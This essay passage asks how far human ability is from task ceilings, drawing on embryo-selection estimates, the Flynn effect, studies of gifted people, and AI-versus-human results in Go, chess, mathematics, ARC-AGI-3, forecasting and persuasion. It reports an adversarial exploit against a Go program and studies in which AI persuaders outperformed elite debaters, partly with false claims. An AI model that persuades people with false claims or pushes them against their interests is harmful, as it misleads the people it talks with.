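A polygenic score can predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Genetic variants may be associated with high test scores because they are common in richer or better-educated families. Siblings share a family, so such associations don't help in choosing between embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* measured the drop in prediction between siblings in 2025, using 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from England and Wales. For adults' general ability, the standardised effect of the score was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 between twins.

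*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, whose final version came out in 2026, had much better results. Its score explained 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the effect was 0.355, 88% of its size among unrelated people. The test is unreliable because it takes only a few minutes. After the researchers corrected for this and added data from American children, the effect between siblings rose to 0.448. But outsiders can't reproduce that prediction, because the score is part of a commercial product and the researchers haven't published the full method.

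Other writers have estimated the most that embryo selection could raise IQ using a genetic score based only on common variants. In 2016 Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6 because it uses a lower heritability estimate, based on siblings. It also reports that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later.

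The table compares these estimates. The figures for the two newer studies come from multiplying the effect between siblings by 15, dividing by √2 and multiplying by 1.54.

| Basis of the estimate | Average gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of genetic effects (Shulman and Bostrom) | 11.5 points |
| Best possible score from common variants (Gwern) | 9 points |
| The same, estimated from siblings (*Science fictions are outpacing science facts*) | 6 points |
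| Score available in 2019 (Karavani and colleagues) | 3 points |
| Score tested on twins in 2025 (*Polygenic score prediction*) | 2.4 points |
| Commercial score (*Within-family validation*) | 5.8 points, or 7.3 after correcting for the unreliable test |

The corrected figure of 7.3 is above the ceiling of 6, but the two needn't conflict, because the ceiling comes from scores on imperfect tests. If the commercial score is as good as its developers report, genetic prediction has improved a lot since 2019. Even so, a gain of 6 or 7 points is about half a standard deviation, and many people already score that far above average.

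The practical gain would probably be smaller. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the 2019 study, notes that not every embryo that looks healthy leads to a birth, and that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for height or health get a smaller gain in each trait. Selecting for a higher IQ could also bring unwanted traits, because genes linked to higher IQ are linked to anorexia and autism.

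### Far beyond the observed range

Shulman and Bostrom expected one round of embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought the changes could be very large if scientists could also turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm. Scientists could then select the best embryos, breed a new generation from them in the laboratory within months, and repeat this for many generations before any child was born.

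If each of ten rounds added 11.5 points, the average IQ would reach 215. That is about 20 points above the top scorer among eight billion people, so the figure would have no clear meaning. The calculation also assumes that the genetic differences don't shrink from round to round, but selection and inbreeding would both reduce them unless the breeders started with many donors.

Adding up the effects of individual variants works well within the range that researchers have observed. The twin study found no sign that the score predicted mental abilities less well at the extremes. But a few thousand people include hardly anyone more than four standard deviations from the average. Two variants that help a little on their own might do harm together, and nobody would notice if the combination had never occurred. Some results within the observed range are also unexplained. *Science fictions are outpacing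 science facts* describes an analysis of British data in which variants linked to higher scores in children who had them tended to be linked to lower scores in children when only their parents had them. Its author suspects some unknown source of error.

Breeders can move a trait in farm animals far outside its original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same food. At eight weeks the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one about 4.2. Intensive breeding for growth has also left many chickens with weak legs and strained hearts. The weight increase is good evidence that human genes could produce people who surpass the best so far. It doesn't show how far intelligence could rise, because brains differ from breast muscle, and weight is far easier to measure than intelligence beyond the top of every test.

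### How much the ablest people achieve

If humans were already near the task ceiling in most fields, extra ability should make little difference among the most able people. Several researchers have looked for such a plateau, with mixed results.

Differences in performance are large. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks the least and most intelligent humans are close together on any scale that includes animals and machines. AI Impacts doesn't estimate the space above the human range, and it accepts that skill and motivation may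 explain much of the difference in output, as they may for star scientists.

Ordinary school tests can't rank the most able children, because many of them get nearly everything right. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which solved this by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American test for university applicants. Researchers have followed thousands of the highest scorers for decades. Within the top 1%, those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Of 320 people who scored in the top 0.01%, about 44% had a doctorate by age 38, compared with roughly 2% of American adults.

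The highest scorers may also have had more encouragement. The study helped many of them take advanced courses early, which could have widened the gap. But these results give no sign that extra ability stopped being useful within the top 1%.

In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris asked the same question about the whole population. They used four long-term studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States, and compared test scores in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Higher scores generally went with better outcomes. They found no score above which more ability stopped helping or became a disadvantage. A sample of this size contains about 485 people in the top 1% but only about five in the top 0.01%, so it can't show much about the very highest scorers.

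Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol did find a plateau in 2023, when they compared the wages of 59,387 Swedish men with their scores on a test from military conscription. Men who earned more had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

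This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the Swedish study measured how able the highest earners are, while the others measured how well the most able people do. Suppose that pay rises steadily with ability, but a few people at every level of ability get enormous salaries through luck, ambition or family connections. The most able people would still earn the most on average. But the highest earners would mainly be these exceptions, and most of them would be only moderately able, because there are many more moderately able people than brilliant ones. Pay is also a poor measure of difficult thinking, since a mathematician may solve a problem that no banker could and still earn much less.

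Together, these studies provide little evidence that extra intelligence stops being useful at the top of the human range. They can't show how much a mind above that range would gain from being more intelligent.

### A century of rising scores

The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century is called the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who drew attention to it in the 1980s. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined studies of almost four million people in 31 countries, dating from 1909 to 2013. Scores rose by about 0.28 points a year overall, and by about 0.41 points a year on tests of *fluid* reasoning, which use unfamiliar problems and require little stored knowledge.

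At 0.28 points a year, the population took about nine years to gain the 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues expected from choosing among five embryos, and it did so without any selection. A population's genes don't change that quickly. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found more direct evidence in the test scores of Norwegian conscripts, which rose for men born up to about the mid-1970s and then fell. The rise and the fall also appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the changes can't have come mainly from some kinds of family having more children than others.

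Schooling is probably part of the explanation. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Better nutrition and health may have helped too.

If the scores meant the same thing throughout, the average person in 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this was absurd. He argued that people had learned to think in categories and hypotheticals, as science and modern schooling require. If you asked someone in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common, they might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer shows knowledge of dogs and rabbits, but to earn the marks they would have had to say that both are mammals.

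Part of the rise therefore reflects better preparation for tests, and part may reflect better reasoning. Either way, the scores of 1909 were not the highest that human brains could achieve, because people with much the same genes later scored higher. The recent falls in Norway and some other countries don't show that scores have reached a biological limit, because a limit would make them level off. Something else must be lowering them.

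## Machines measured against the best humans

Comparing people with one another can't show how much better than all of them a mind could be, but comparing them with a machine sometimes can. If a program beats the best humans at a task, they weren't performing it as well as possible. The program's lead is a minimum estimate of how much better they could have been, since the program may also be well below the limit. If the program loses, we learn much less. In 1990 any chess computer would have lost a match to the world champion, although much better chess than his was possible.

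A machine that beats humans by a little doesn't prove they were far from the limit. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 51% of the time. A program that notices this and always guesses heads will be right 51% of the time, while people who see no pattern and guess evenly will be right 50% of the time. Over enough tosses the program is almost certain to come out ahead, but no mind could beat those people by more than one percentage point.

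### Programs that learned without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero taught itself from the rules alone, so its strength cannot come from having absorbed human culture more thoroughly than any person can. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017, and that AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 89–11. If the best humans had been close to perfect play, there would have been no room for two such large steps above them, and Ke Jie himself said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

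Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used much the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It worked like this:

1. A neural network with random settings looks at a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search tries out the promising moves and the replies to them, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
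3. The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its guesses are closer to the moves the search preferred and to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games at once. By the end of its training it had played about 44 million games, roughly 200 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for 60 years. Because AlphaZero learned from so many games, its victory doesn't contradict Chollet's view that humans are close to the best possible at learning from a few examples.

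Speed also explains much of the machines' lead. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero gave the full program a rating of 5,185, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without searching. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900. The program would therefore probably have lost to the best professionals without its search. This isn't quite a fair test of the network's judgement, since the professionals could still think ahead.

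Strong Go programs can now be trained on less hardware. Liu and Wang (2026) report in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* that their program reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics processors, using no human games or search during training.

Ke Jie's verdict on Go would be too harsh for chess, where human players had discovered a good deal for themselves. AlphaZero independently found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings and played them often during its training.

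Each of these programs proves that there is room above the best human play in only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although AlphaZero used one method for all three games, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The programs are also imperfect at their own games. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a tactic that a human opponent would easily have noticed.

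### How Go players improved after 2016

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how many percentage points each move took off the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's preferred move, and subtracted that number from 100. If KataGo's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97.

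The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points for ordinary moves and 1.1 for novel ones. A novel move is the first in a game to depart from every earlier recorded game. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so gains of 0.6 points per move add up to roughly 18 percentage points if the opponent hasn't improved as well.

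Players could have memorised the program's moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% had also improved. Moves after move 20 had improved too, and by then 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

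The programs probably caused the improvement, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The paper also reports that younger players gained more than older ones, and that the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years.

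One weakness is that KataGo, which judged the moves, is similar to the programs players learned from, so a player who copies their style may get higher marks even for moves that aren't really better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that human moves have matched an algorithm's choices much more often since 2017, but also that they had been slowly converging with those choices over the previous 300 years, when nobody could have been copying a computer. This suggests that the moves the programs choose are good for reasons people can discover unaided, though much more slowly.

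A long plateau among experts is weak evidence of a biological limit, even in a field as old and competitive as Go. Professional players trained from childhood, competed for a living and had centuries of theory to study, so before 2016 the best explanation for 66 flat years might have been that they had reached the limit of the human brain. But players with the same kind of brain improved within two years once they could learn from stronger Go programs.

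### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some of what a machine has learned might still be too hard for any human to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and humans didn't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity for the line of play it chose with its activity for lines it rejected, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and then those that human games could account for just as well. The grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

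| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king so that it could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and a lasting advantage. The grandmaster given this puzzle had chosen a natural developing move instead, and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it.

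Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more because no comparison group of grandmasters practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The participants may simply have learned to look for strange moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who apparently didn't learn a concept that involved gaining space while a pawn behind. He found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards because he thought his opponent could keep the extra pawn.

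The results give some support to universality, since people could learn ideas that no human had taught them. But the researchers had kept only the concepts that were easiest to pass on, and some of the strongest players alive still got about half the answers wrong. They may be able to understand each idea but never use them all as well as AlphaZero does.

### How far the best human is from perfect chess

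Vinding uses chess to argue that the best humans are closer to perfection than people assume. A beginner has a rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated about 3600. On these figures, Carlsen has covered about 78% of the distance from a beginner to perfect play.

The same figures can make him look a long way off. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated d points below an opponent can expect a score of

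E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 718 points, 10^(718/400) is about 62, so the expected score is 1/63, or 1.6%. In 100 games against the perfect machine, Carlsen could expect about three draws and 97 defeats. The gap between him and perfect play would be about the same as the gap between him and a strong club player.

The estimated ceiling also looks too low. By 2025 CCRL, one of the main computer rating lists, had Stockfish at about 3650, and engines have presumably improved since. No program can play better than perfectly, so either the estimate was wrong or the two ratings are on different scales.

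The human and program ratings may be on different scales. An Elo rating describes results within a group of players who play one another, and only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change the predicted results of games between programs. Humans and programs hardly ever play each other in rated games, so nothing keeps the two lists aligned. The same is true of Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains that AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 could come only from games against other programs, because humans would lose every match. If that rating were on the same scale as the best human's 3,900, the human could expect to win about one game in 1,600, and nobody is going to play enough games to check this.

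Draws cause a different problem because they can hide a player's errors. Experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a player can make small errors and still get the best possible result. Suppose a program drew 99 of 100 games against a perfect opponent and lost one. Its score of 49.5% would put it only about 3.5 rating points below perfection, even if it chose an inferior move in every game. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, but its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 victory in Go, where draws almost never happen, corresponds to a lead of about 360.

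The rating gap between the top human and the top program predicts how often the human would lose, but not how much worse the human's moves are. Draws also reduce rating differences at the top of the scale, so a maximum rating only a few hundred points above the best programs may partly result from the rules of chess.

Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so the ceiling for these positions is known exactly. In one of them, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence, and a grandmaster would have almost no chance of finding them all. But in simple endings with a king and one pawn, grandmasters rarely make a mistake. Grandmasters are therefore at or near the ceiling in some positions and far below it in others.

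### Mathematics in 2026

Machines have recently caught up with people in mathematics, as they did earlier in board games. Mathematics is closer to the work behind nuclear weapons and the internet than board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath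 problems. But the corrections can't explain most of such a large rise.

Mathematicians wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so a perfect score doesn't put a machine above the best human on any single problem. The machine may well do better than any one person on the whole set, because the problems come from different specialities. Once a machine has a perfect score, a better system can't score higher.

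Open problems have no such cap. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web reports that they include claimed results about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, two of the most famous subjects in mathematics (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

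Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Such a check is very strong evidence that the proof is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and that the result is new and important. OpenAI accepts that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to check them.

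Mach

ines' results have been mistaken for new ones before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful, and perhaps beyond any human reader, but GPT-5 had searched the literature rather than solved the problems itself.

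Language models such as GPT-5 learn from a large share of what people have written, so their mathematics draws on centuries of human culture. In that respect they are more like a mathematical community than a single mathematician. Their lead in mathematics may come partly from the breadth of that text, whereas AlphaZero's lead in chess can't have come from human games, because it learned by playing against itself.

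Repeated attempts make the comparison with one person even harder. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a program like Lean can recognise a correct proof. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A company with enough computers can make those attempts in an afternoon, and the published proof would look the same as one from a system that succeeded the first time.

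Even so, human mathematicians were below the task ceiling if even a few of the new results are correct and specialists had failed for decades to find them, because the literature was available to everyone. The results don't show how much of the room for improvement a single unaided mind could use, or whether a human brain with better training might have found them.

### Games without instructions

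ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives players little chance to benefit from reading. It consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and even what counts as winning. Humans can solve every game. The best AI score in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, was 0.50%.

People who think that humans are near the limit of learning efficiency could hardly have asked for a better result. It didn't last. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for a new model from Anthropic. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) has two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day:

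| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and decides what earlier information it can still see. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The higher figure is more relevant to what a machine can do at its best, much as a test of a mathematician's ability would usually allow a pencil. The difference between the two suggests that most of the model's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already seen and done.

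Even the original machine score of 0.50% was no better evidence that humans are near a limit than human victories over the chess computers of 1990. The new scores don't prove that humans are far from the limit either. The test can show that machines have caught up with people but not that they have overtaken them, because people already solve all the games and nobody can score more than 100%. To measure how much room there is above human ability, researchers would need games that the best humans solve slowly or not at all.

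### Forecasting and irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games like chess give people the wrong idea of how far AI can surpass humans. They say machines win at chess because humans are slow, and speed is irrelevant to most real work. They expect AI to far outperform humans at few real tasks. Some important tasks have a lot of irreducible error, and they think human performance in these is "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting political events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

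This combines two claims that need separate evidence: that the irreducible error is large, and that people add hardly any error of their own. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads on every toss, which is right 70% of the time, so the irreducible error is 30%. But people in experiments like this often guess heads on only about 70% of tosses, as if they were trying to match the coin. They are then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so they add 12 percentage points of error to an irreducible error that is already large.

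Forecasting tournaments usually ask for a probability and grade it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and you always forecast a 70% chance of heads, your average score will be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the best anyone can do. If you always say 80%, it will be 0.22. An error of ten percentage points raises the average score by only 0.01, so a small difference in scores can reflect quite a large difference in knowledge.

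In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting contest in which lower scores are better. *Superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, the model's would have been off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question, since 0.14² is about 0.02. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, another forecasting contest, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants, ahead of most of the humans but behind the best.

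Those results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't *meaningfully* outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software. But the results predate the models of 2026, and machines may have overtaken superforecasters since. A narrow machine victory wouldn't refute the prediction, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

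Nobody knows the lowest possible score on a real tournament, because elections happen once and don't come with a known probability. Superforecasters, at 0.081, would be nearly perfect if it were 0.075, but far from perfect if it were 0.03. The best available test is to compare the scores of successive machines. If much more capable systems all level off just below the superforecasters' score, that would suggest a floor. If each new generation scores clearly lower than the last, humans were not near the limit, even if the first machine to beat them did so only narrowly.

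### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with some of the best human persuaders, with 6,923 people as the audience. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

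The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
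| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further, so the AI systems had more than one and a half times the debaters' effect. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. These results suggest that people are not near the limit of persuasion in this setting.

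The lead came from the length and speed of the AI's replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much opinions changed, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. So the machines may have been no better than the debaters at choosing what to say, even though they could say more.

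Narayanan and Kapoor are right that speed is one of the main human weaknesses, but in these debates it mattered outside board games. Coaching couldn't remove the disadvantage. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, and their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Go professionals had years to study better moves and could play them as quickly as their old ones, but nobody can learn to type 294 words in a second.

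In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The experiment doesn't test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier study that used £20 donations, because people often give to charity willingly and the cost to them is small. Talking someone into handing over their savings or leaving a dangerous machine switched on might be much harder, for people and for AI.

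The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. People's existing beliefs and how much attention they pay may limit lasting persuasion more than the persuader's ability does. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the ceiling for lasting changes of mind is low, even though humans were well below the ceiling for a 14-minute conversation.
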